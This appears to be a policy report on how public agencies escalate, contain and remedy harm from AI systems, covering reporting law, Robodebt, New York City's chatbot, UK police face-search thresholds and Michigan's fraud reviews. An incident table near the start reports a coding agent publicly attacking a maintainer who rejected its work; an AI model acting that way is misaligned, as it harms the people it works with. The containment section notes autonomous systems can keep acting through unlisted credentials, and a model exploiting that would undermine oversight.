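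| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| An AI agent platform left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Police in India disrupted an alleged ricin plot, with AI involvement unconfirmed | Discard |
| A military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
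| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A linked network seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate |

The framework worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage campaign. It worked less well where harm built up from many small interactions. The severity gate requires level 4, but the Grok images and the psychological harm each scored level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none. Gomez and colleagues report that both passed once the assessors grouped the small harms together. The scale has no method for adding up harm across categories, so those two results appear to depend on the assessors' judgement that the total was severe.

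The same team designed the framework, chose the incidents and graded them, so the ten results can't show how reliable the framework would be if others used it. Most of the incidents involved general-purpose models from leading AI companies, and none involved an agency refusing a benefit or raising a debt against someone. The test is more useful for exposing weaknesses in the design of escalation rules. Gomez and colleagues describe four, all of which can occur in an agency's plan.

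Many reporting rules apply only after harm is confirmed. Under California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. By contrast, the International Health Regulations require a country to report even a single case of smallpox immediately. An agency can keep a similar list of events that staff always report to senior leaders, which might include an arrest based on a disputed face match, a child wrongly taken from a parent, and legal advice that a system's decisions may be unlawful.

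Rules also tend to assess each incident separately, which can understate the total harm from many similar incidents. At the peak, Grok users generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5, so a scale applied image by image would never reach the top level, however many images there were. The same problem arises when a system makes many wrong benefit decisions and each is rated separately.

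Other rules set thresholds that nobody can measure in practice. An EU reporting duty applies when someone infringes legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, but staff first have to know which obligations those are and what a breach would look like in their data. SB 53, by contrast, sets numerical thresholds, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. These are easy to apply, but almost nothing a welfare office could do wrong would meet them. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's intermediate thresholds for computer failures at financial firms, which include more than 10% of users affected, more than 24 hours' duration and a loss above €100,000.

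Finally, nearly all escalation rules are written for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That harm did not begin on any particular day. The hypothetical fraud system described earlier also causes ongoing harm. It wrongly flags 1,980 honest claimants every month while working as well as it did when the agency approved it.

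### Grouping small incidents and setting tolerances

Two of the remedies that Gomez and colleagues propose suit agencies well. The simpler one is to grade incidents that share a cause as a single incident. Suppose a benefits system misreads payslips from one large employer, and over six weeks caseworkers in different offices correct 45 delayed payments. Under Virginia's scale, each error is a minor inaccuracy that staff found and fixed, so the agency has 45 incidents at level 3. Graded together, the errors are a series of wrong automated decisions about benefits, which is level 1.

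The financial rules already require firms to combine related failures that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues extend this to technical causes, model capabilities and the context of use, with a different time window for each. Agency staff seldom know the cause when a report arrives, but they can start by grouping reports that involve the same system, version and kind of error, and split the group later if the causes differ. A workable trigger might be three such reports in 30 days. Some groups will prove to be coincidences, each taking an analyst an afternoon to investigate.

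The other remedy is for harm that never stops. The agency sets a tolerance for the rate of harm and escalates when the rate exceeds it, much as banks compare fraud losses with a baseline. For example, a pension office might pay 100,000 people and, on past experience, wrongly suspend 20 of them a month. If the underlying rate stays the same, the monthly count will reach 30 by chance about once every four years, and 35 less than once in 50 years. The office could therefore alert the system's owner when the count reaches 30 and the head of the agency when it reaches 35. If staff estimate the rate from an audit sample, they can use the sample's alarm limit as the tolerance.

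Gomez and colleagues argue that an abnormal change in harm is a more useful trigger than the presence of harm, which would set off the alarm permanently. This makes sense for a global chatbot, but it is risky for a public agency because it treats the starting rate of harm as acceptable. For example, a steady 20 wrongful pension suspensions a month would not set off the alarm, even though each leaves someone without a pension. A system that is unlawful from its first day may also never show a change in its rate of harm. An agency should therefore also set a ceiling on harm that does not depend on past performance, and have a senior official approve it in writing. It should treat legality separately from both thresholds.

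Incidents with the same figures can also cause different amounts of suffering. A month's delay may merely inconvenience someone with savings but lead to eviction for someone without. Gomez and colleagues note that existing severity scales don't account for this and suggest adjusting the grade for the vulnerability of the people affected. A benefits agency could easily do this by raising an incident one level when it affects people who rely on the payment as their main income.

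### Reporting under the EU AI Act

So far the agency has been escalating within its own walls. In the European Union, the AI Act will also require reports to a regulator about "serious incidents". As Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, it covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
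- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition excludes near misses. The item on fundamental rights matters most for agencies, because a wrongful refusal or arrest rarely kills anyone but may well involve discrimination. The definition also covers harm that a system causes "indirectly", so face-matching software that led to an arrest isn't excluded just because an officer made the decision.

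Reporting falls mainly on the vendor, which the Act calls the provider. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, in the country where it happened. The provider must do so as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within these limits:

| Serious incident | Latest report after becoming aware |
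|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, including infringements of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

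The agency is usually the deployer. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If the agency can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. An agency that developed its own system is the provider, so it must meet every deadline in the table. The 15-day period can begin when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so if an agency takes ten days to tell its vendor, the vendor may have only five left to report it.

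The European Commission's *AI Act* lists some AI that controls access to essential public services among high-risk uses. The Act's annex includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. However, the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a vendor would have no duty under Article 73 to report such software even if it raised thousands of false debts.

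The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents in September 2025. The Commission took comments until 7 November and expected the final version to apply from August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. No final version appears to have followed, probably because the law was changing.

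The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The European Union explained in the regulation's opening recitals that technical standards and national supervision were both late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. For a public agency the dates are now as follows:

| System | Duties for high-risk AI begin |
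|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as deciding benefits or screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| System already in use before the relevant date, with no significant change in design since | 2 August 2030 |

The last row applies to systems intended for public authorities. A comparable system that only private firms use is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but an agency running an older benefits model may have two more years.

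The amendment did not postpone Article 73, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions it did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so vendors probably have little to report until December 2027. Article 26 is certainly postponed, so until then an agency that wants its vendor and the regulator to exchange information promptly should rely on the contract.

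The amendment also changes who receives some reports. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as with many commercial chatbots, the company generally reports to the Commission's AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. Exceptions include systems that police and border authorities provide themselves.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

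Incidents in different countries are hard to compare because different laws require different reporting forms. In 2025 the OECD published a voluntary common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria for describing an AI incident but no deadlines. Sidhu and colleagues compare it with the Commission's draft form, which mostly covers details that identify the product, including its serial number and software version. The OECD's framework covers more about how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. It also covers whether the AI caused the harm directly or contributed to it, and includes categories such as human error and over-reliance.

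When a government system causes harm, the biggest difference between the Commission's form and the OECD's framework may be who counts as affected. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the form focuses on users, while the framework covers a wider range of people. The user of a fraud model is the caseworker, not the claimant whose payments stop. An agency that follows the OECD's criteria in its own log will therefore record the claimant, whom it most needs to identify. It should lose little by doing so, since the Commission's draft guidance aims to align with the OECD's framework, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

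Even the end date field needs a definition. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. In government those days may be years apart, so an agency should record both.

### The United States and Australia

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 73, and the federal AI memorandum M-25-21 does not create one. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires agencies to tell Congress about a major security incident, such as a leak of a large number of pension files, within seven days. No comparable deadline applies when an agency's model wrongly stops the same number of pensions.

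State laws on AI incidents mostly concern companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53 gives these developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition of an incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Neither law covers a county welfare office that buys a fraud-detection model, so a template like Virginia's may contain the only deadlines that apply to that office.

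Australia's December 2025 National AI Plan relies mainly on existing laws instead of a separate AI act. The firm external deadline comes from privacy law, which gives an agency 30 days to assess a suspected data breach and requires it to notify the regulator and the people at risk if serious harm is likely. A debt notice based on a wrong calculation isn't a data breach, since no information has been lost or has reached anyone outside the agency.

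### Robodebt as a failure of escalation

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when nobody is required to escalate problems. The scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported to the Department of Human Services with their annual income in tax records. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so when people did not supply payslips, the department divided their annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly figure.

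For example, someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Their annual income is A$13,000. Averaging spreads this evenly as A$500 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights on benefits, so the claimant appears to have concealed A$6,500 and receives a debt notice.

When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, it put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation and legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after claimants reopened the case using evidence that a royal commission had uncovered. The commission also heard evidence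 linking the debts to suicides.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced how officials repeatedly received warnings but did not stop the scheme.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, advised that debts based on averaging might not comply with it | Officials continued to develop the scheme |
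| February 2015 | A brief told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need new legislation | The later cabinet proposal stated that it would not |
| January 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a surge of public complaints | The April report recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients, but did not rule on whether averaging was lawful |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt | The department did not appeal, and went on averaging in other cases |
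| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice found no legal basis for the practice | Social Services left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not support a debt | The government announced the halt on 19 November |

The Royal Commission found that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal position had apparently changed. Morrison rejects the finding. Either way, the 2014 advice remained with the officials preparing the scheme, who had good reason to want it to proceed. A rule that sent any doubt about legality to someone outside the project would at least have put the question to a person with no stake in the answer.

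Appeals failed as a warning because the tribunal's first tier does not publish its decisions and the department accepted its losses there. An appeal to the second tier would have produced a public ruling on the practice, but by conceding each case, the department limited the effect of each loss to one debt. When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced it to zero before a judge could rule on the practice. Under a grouping rule, Carney's first ruling would have required someone to grade every debt that used the same method, but instead the scheme ran for another 32 months.

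An outside body is useful only if it learns what the agency knows. The Royal Commission found that the two departments misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 inquiry. Ministers and officials then used the Ombudsman's published report to defend the scheme, although it had never settled whether the scheme was lawful. The Commission recommended that the departments' leaders have a statutory duty to assist such investigations.

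Neither template's technical triggers would have been much help, because averaging worked as its designers intended and its accuracy did not decline. The scheme caused harm from the first notices, so a tolerance based on its own early results would have included that harm as normal. Under either scale, the condition on harm to benefits or livelihood would have put the incident at the top level as soon as anyone accepted that the debts were wrong. A fast response would still have depended on someone having the authority to stop the scheme. After the Solicitor-General's advice arrived on 24 September 2019, the department took another eight weeks to end its reliance on averaging.

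## Stopping or limiting a system that is causing harm

Containment means stopping or limiting further harm before anyone knows the cause. The official authorized to pause a system can often order something less drastic than a full shutdown. The table lists eight measures, from mildest to strongest.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to users | Some reliance on wrong output | Almost nothing | Users ignore it or cannot check the output |
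| Human review of every adverse decision | Errors that a reviewer can spot | Staff time and some delay | Reviewers approve whatever the system suggests |
| Changed threshold | The least certain flags or matches | Some correct flags or matches | High-scoring errors remain |
| Exclusion of a group or case type | Errors confined to those cases | Slower service for the people excluded | The fault is wider, or staff can't identify the cases |
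| Return to an earlier version | Faults that an update introduced | Improvements made since | The fault is older than the update |
| Withdrawn access or credentials | New actions by a system that acts by itself | The useful work it was doing | Another account still works, or tasks stay half done |
| Hold on adverse decisions only | New denials, debts and penalties | Delay for everyone whose case is on hold | The queue outgrows the staff, or wrong approvals continue |
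| Full shutdown | All new output | Everything the system did well | The fallback process is slow or inaccurate |

An agency can combine these measures, for example by holding denials today and returning to an earlier version tomorrow. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), written mainly for security teams, adds two partial measures: limiting how many requests a system accepts and restricting only its riskiest features.

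### Warnings and edited instructions: New York City's chatbot

In October 2023, New York City began piloting a chatbot to help business owners deal with city government. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2023) presented it as the first of its kind citywide. In March 2024, reporters from the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY found that the chatbot was giving unlawful advice. According to Wilkins, in *Fight City Hall*, it told employers that they could take a portion of their workers' tips and told shop owners that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 law forbids.

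Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams kept New York City's chatbot online while admitting that its answers were "wrong in some areas". The page already warned users that the bot might occasionally produce incorrect or harmful content. The city strengthened this warning by calling the bot "a beta product", urging users to double-check its answers and telling them not to treat those answers as legal advice. THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) found that the bot was still encouraging illegal behaviour after the change.

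A warning that a chatbot's answers may be wrong helps only if the user can easily check them. A café owner asks about tips because she doesn't know the rule, and if she has to look it up anyway, the chatbot hasn't saved her any work. The warning also doesn't protect a waiter who loses his tips because of a wrong answer, since he never sees it.

Adams also said he had told his team to fix the problems. The quickest fix for a chatbot is usually to edit its instructions, the text that the model reads before each conversation. The template from the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics lists this among its containment measures, along with removing faulty material from the documents that a chatbot draws on.

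Editing a chatbot's instructions doesn't guarantee that the fault is gone. In ordinary software, a rule can block an output every time, but an instruction to a language model only makes the right answer more likely. The chatbot may answer correctly when someone asks "Can I take my staff's tips?" and still answer wrongly when an owner asks about covering card fees from the tip jar. It may even get the first question wrong the next time someone asks it.

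If staff ask the edited bot 50 varied questions about tips and it answers them all correctly, its true error rate on such questions could still plausibly be as high as 6%. With 300 correct answers, that upper limit falls to about 1%, but only for questions about tips. In the example Wilkins quotes, the bot gave information about tips and then drew the wrong conclusion from it. It may make the same kind of mistake about rent or wages, so staff need to test other subjects as well. Until they have, it is safer to block the whole subject and send users to the official page, although a filter will miss some phrasings too.

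Julia Stoyanovich of New York University called New York City's approach to its AI chatbot "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate answers.

New York City decided to withdraw its AI chatbot only after a change of mayor. Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, announced the chatbot's end that month at a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business*. The city had no date for taking it down as of 30 January, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*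 (2026). Vice's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot* later described it as gone but also gave no date, so it probably went offline in early 2026.

The bot stayed up for at least 22 months after the first reports of unlawful advice, and the city seems to have ended it mainly for financial reasons. Yet shutting it down in 2024 would have harmed the public very little, since nobody's income depended on it and the city's business website already had the official information.

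### Human review and a changed threshold: police face searches in the UK

Police in the UK faced a harder choice, because limiting their system could leave crimes unsolved. Forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. A search can leave out every candidate whose similarity score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more low-scoring candidates, whether or not they are the person police are looking for.

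The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the tests described in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs from a 2022 evaluation of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for those people in a database of about 180,000 images. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and not in it in 3,914. A false positive is a search that returns a candidate when the person is not in the database.

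| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

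At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 0.1% for white women and about a hundred times as high for Black women. At 0.70, the rate for Black women was only about five times that for white women, but far more people in every group were at risk of a false match. An agency that compared the thresholds by this ratio alone would choose 0.70, the more harmful setting.

In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine in ten false positives and lost fewer than 2% of the correct matches. The same change would lose more real suspects in practice, because the laboratory used mostly clear photographs, and a blurred still from a security camera tends to score lower even against the right person. The live database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, so each search has more chances to find a stranger who looks similar.

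Wilding and Boffey, who saw internal documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for potential matches, which significantly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the change had reduced bias but cited a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

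The forces' concern was reasonable because a search that returns nobody may leave a rapist unidentified. But a wrong candidate also counts as a potential match, so the drop to 14% doesn't show how many real suspects the police lost. The council could have measured this by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds. It might also have kept the higher threshold for most crimes and allowed a lower one for the most serious, with a second officer checking each result.

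Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak reason to override fundamental rights. The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, objected that nobody had told it about the bias. Hanson (2025) confirmed in *Biometrics*, a written answer to Parliament, that ministers knew of the bias by October 2024. The ICO found out only in late November 2025, about a week before the results became public, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

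The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The government's summary puts the chance of finding the right person at over 99% at the operational setting. The laboratory's table suggests that this means a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was roughly 10% or more.

With the lower threshold back in place, human review was the main protection. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer compares them again, and both must seek other evidence before anyone acts. After the tests, the police reissued their training and guidance on these checks. The Home Office bought a new algorithm that the laboratory found could run without statistically significant bias, and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces were using the current one. But the new system was still awaiting operational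 tests in March 2026, according to a minister's written answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026). Jones added that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead and not evidence, and that in a small number of cases officers had acted inappropriately because they relied on matches (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, relaying a Guardian report). Inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, more than two years after police chiefs first learned of the problem. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software, quotes the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches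 in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned a possible match. This suggests that the higher threshold was not back in use, although the count may not cover the same searches as the earlier figures.

According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. That is weak reassurance, because CaraComp relays a finding that police do not always log their use of the software. Someone whom officers question and release may never learn that a face search was the reason. A week before the inspectorate reported, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new laws and an independent watchdog.

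Human review can fail in the same way in a benefits office. It works best when reviewers have information that the system lacked, which may mean phoning the claimant. An agency can test its reviewers by adding denials it knows to be wrong to their queue and counting how many they catch.

### Exclusions, earlier versions and withdrawn access

Excluding a case type works well when staff know where the fault lies. If a system misreads payslips from one large employer, caseworkers can process claims from that employer's staff by hand while other claims proceed normally. Excluding a group of people is much harder. Police, for example, could not reasonably stop searching for female suspects because their software makes more errors with women. An agency may also lack the data to identify the group, and the exclusion may itself be discriminatory if those people then wait longer for a decision.

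The Virginia template recommends returning to a previously validated version if the error followed a model update. This can take minutes if the agency or its vendor has kept the old version. It doesn't help if the fault predates the update, or if the law has changed and both versions apply the same outdated income limit. It would not have helped the British police either, because versions before the 2021 upgrade found fewer correct matches and had similar problems with bias, according to Wilding and Boffey.

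Some systems act by themselves, for example by updating case files or paying invoices. Staff can stop such a system by revoking its credentials, the passwords or digital keys that let it into other systems. Removing only its permission to make changes is often better, because the system can still read files and propose actions, and staff can see what it would have done without further damage.

Revoking a system's credentials fails to stop it if the system shares an account with other software or has a second key that nobody listed. A sudden stop can also leave work half finished. For example, if the system has closed someone's old claim but not yet opened the new one, that person has no claim. Staff should list the unfinished tasks at once and complete or reverse them by hand.

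### Holding denials or stopping everything

Suppose a benefits system makes 1,000 decisions a day, including 200 denials, and a fault makes 40 of those denials wrong. Each wrongful denial takes 60 days to correct, so one day's decisions cause 2,400 person-days of harm (40 × 60). Stopping the system and deciding every case by hand would make all 1,000 people wait five days longer. Holding only the denials for five days while staff check them would delay 200 people.

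| Response | Extra waiting | Harm from wrongful denials | Total person-days for each day's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the system running | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Stop everything | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Hold denials only | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

By this count, a full stop does about twice as much harm as the fault, while the hold does less than half as much. The hold reduces harm only if staff find enough of the wrongful denials during the five days. If they catch 17 of each day's 40, it prevents 1,020 person-days of harm and causes 1,000.

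Whether holding denials for review does less harm than the fault also depends on staffing. Checking 200 denials a day at half an hour each takes 100 hours, or about 13 full-time people. Ten people could check only about 150, so the queue would grow by 50 a day and the wait would rise from five days to 12 in about three weeks. Beyond 12 days, the hold would cause more than 2,400 person-days of waiting for each day's 200 denials, which is worse than the fault. An agency short of reviewers could start with the denials that would leave someone without their main income.

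Counting every person-day equally makes the hold look more harmful than it is. Of the 200 people waiting, 160 are waiting for a correct refusal. They lose some time to appeal or seek help elsewhere, but not money they were entitled to. A full stop would also delay the 800 people whose claims the system would have approved, so together with the 40 it would have wrongly refused, 840 people would go without income for five days.

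Hardship also grows with time. Someone who waits five days for a payment may have to borrow from a relative, while someone who waits 60 may be evicted. Twelve five-day waits total the same 60 person-days as one 60-day wait, but probably cause much less suffering. The sum also assumes that the agency eventually corrects all 40 wrongful denials. Many people never appeal, so without the hold some would lose the benefit permanently.

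If the system reviews existing benefits, payments continue during a hold. The 40 people lose nothing, but the agency goes on paying the 160 who no longer qualify. At $20 a day each for five days, that comes to $16,000 for each day's decisions, and the agency may never recover some of that money. A senior official can weigh that figure against 40 people losing their income.

A hold on denials leaves every wrong approval in place. That may be acceptable for small grants, but not for clearing people to foster children. A full shutdown is better if approvals can also harm someone, if staff can't tell which outputs are affected, or if lawyers doubt that the agency can legally use the system at all. With either measure, staff must also pull letters waiting at the printer and recall debts already with collectors.

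### What to copy before anything changes

Each of these measures can destroy evidence. An engineer who edits a chatbot's instructions may overwrite the version that led to the bad advice, and restarting a computer can erase temporary logs. The Virginia template tells staff to preserve logs, prompts, screenshots and system records immediately, but investigators will usually need more.

| System | What to copy |
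|---|---|
| Any system | The version and settings, the logs, the data as it stood when the system used it, and notices sent or waiting |
| Scoring model | The model file or the vendor's version number, the cut-off and every score |
| Face search | The image that police searched with, the candidates and their scores, the threshold, and each reviewer's decision |
| Chatbot | The full instructions, the documents it draws on, any filters, the transcripts and the warning on the page |
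| System that acts by itself | Its accounts and permissions, a record of every action, and unfinished tasks |

The data matters because agencies update their files. If a claimant corrects her income on Tuesday, a file copied on Wednesday won't show why the system refused her on Monday. Settings are just as easy to lose. Unless the British police recorded the threshold with each search, nobody can now tell which searches in 2024 used the higher one. New York City changed the warning on its chatbot's page without announcing it, but THE CITY's report preserves some of the old wording.

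If staff can copy the model and its logs in a few minutes, they should do so before stopping or limiting the system. If copying would take hours, they should hold adverse decisions immediately and then copy, since a hold stops the decision letters without altering the model. They should also switch off automatic deletion and ask the vendor in writing to do the same, because a vendor that deletes its logs after 30 days may otherwise erase the evidence while lawyers are still discussing access.

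Staff should record who made each copy and when, and calculate its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators can then work on a duplicate and later show that the original is intact. The copies need the same limits on access and retention as the original logs.

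## Finding, telling and compensating the people affected

Once the evidence is safe, staff can use it to carry out a look-back review, which re-examines past decisions to find everyone the fault affected. Most of those harmed will probably never have complained. The template from the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics covers this work in one line, "Review and reverse affected decisions if needed", so an agency has to work out the method itself.

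### How to run a look-back review

Suppose a vendor's update on 3 March makes a benefits system count some people's wages twice, and the agency restores the earlier version on the evening of 11 March. In those nine days, the faulty version scores 30,000 claims and refuses 6,000 of them.

Staff start by identifying the dates and system versions affected by the fault. They should take these from the log, since the first complaint may arrive weeks after the first wrong refusal. They should also check a sample of decisions from just outside that period. If the system was already counting wages twice on 1 March, the fault is older than the update and the review has to go back further.

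They then list every decision the faulty version touched. Starting from the complaints is quicker, but it finds few of the people. Suppose 900 of the refusals are wrong. If 10% of those 900 people complain, 5% appeal and 60% of the appeals succeed, the result depends heavily on how the agency defines the group:

| Who counts as affected | Wrongly refused people found | People missed |
|---|---|---|
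| Anyone who won an appeal | 27 | 873 |
| Anyone who complained | 90 | 810 |
| Anyone the faulty version refused | 900 | 0, if staff recheck every case correctly |

Checking all 6,000 refusals at five minutes each would take 500 hours, or about a week's work for 13 people. Staff can find most errors sooner by running the corrected version on the stored data and starting with the refusals it would now approve. That catches only the fault they already know about, so they should also check a few hundred of the other refusals by hand. The list needs to include approved claims too, because double-counted wages may have reduced the payments. The federal duty to offer human review and appeal for high-impact AI helps only the people who ask, so staff still need to do this work.

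As soon as the list exists, the agency should suspend debt collection, penalties and wage deductions for everyone on it, before re-deciding any cases. The drawback is some delay in collecting from people who do owe money.

Staff can then sort the cases by harm. Anyone in custody, without income or about to lose a home comes first, followed by people who have paid money they did not owe.

A caseworker who had no part in the original refusal then decides each case again, on the facts as they stood at the time and without seeing the system's answer. In fraud cases, the caseworker decides separately whether the agency overpaid the person and whether the person lied. It also seems fair to promise that nobody will be left worse off by a review they did not ask for.

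The last step is to trace the effects of the decision outside the agency. A wrong fraud finding may have led a tax office to seize a refund, an employer to deduct wages or a prosecutor to bring charges. Correcting the benefits file does not reverse any of these actions. Staff should list every body that received the finding, send each one the correction and ask for written confirmation that it has acted.

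### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran a large look-back review after it used a computer system, MiDAS, to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. MiDAS compared people's claims with their employers' wage reports. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

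Many mismatches came from averaging, much as in Robodebt. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks of that quarter, including weeks when the person had no job. Partway through the review, the State of Michigan (2017) reported that the agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the cases it reversed.

The agency stopped making decisions by computer alone in August 2015 but did not finish the review until August 2017. The best-known result, that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, is an interim figure reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades (2017) traces it to 20,965 of the 22,427 cases reviewed by then. The final count, in State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers 62,784 cases in which the person received a fraud penalty and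 did not appeal. The last column gives approximate numbers calculated from the published percentages.

| How the agency first decided | Cases | Share reversed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The investigators' cases may have differed from the rest, so the table can't show how much human review helped. Even so, a process that gets 44% of its fraud findings wrong is a weak safeguard.

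People had taken another 4,955 cases through appeals, about 7% of the total, so an agency that relied on appeals would have missed the rest.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received benefits without being entitled to them but had not intended to cheat, so the person usually still owed something. The agency cancelled the fraud finding and began refunding more than $20.8 million. A month earlier, the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017).

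The agency could have moved faster by cancelling every penalty that the computer had imposed alone once the first 22,427 cases showed a 93% error rate. Judging by the final count, this would have cleared about 34,200 wrong findings up to eight months earlier, but it would also have cancelled about 6,000 that the review later upheld. That seems worthwhile, since the agency could still have recovered overpaid benefits and reopened the cases in which it had real evidence of fraud.

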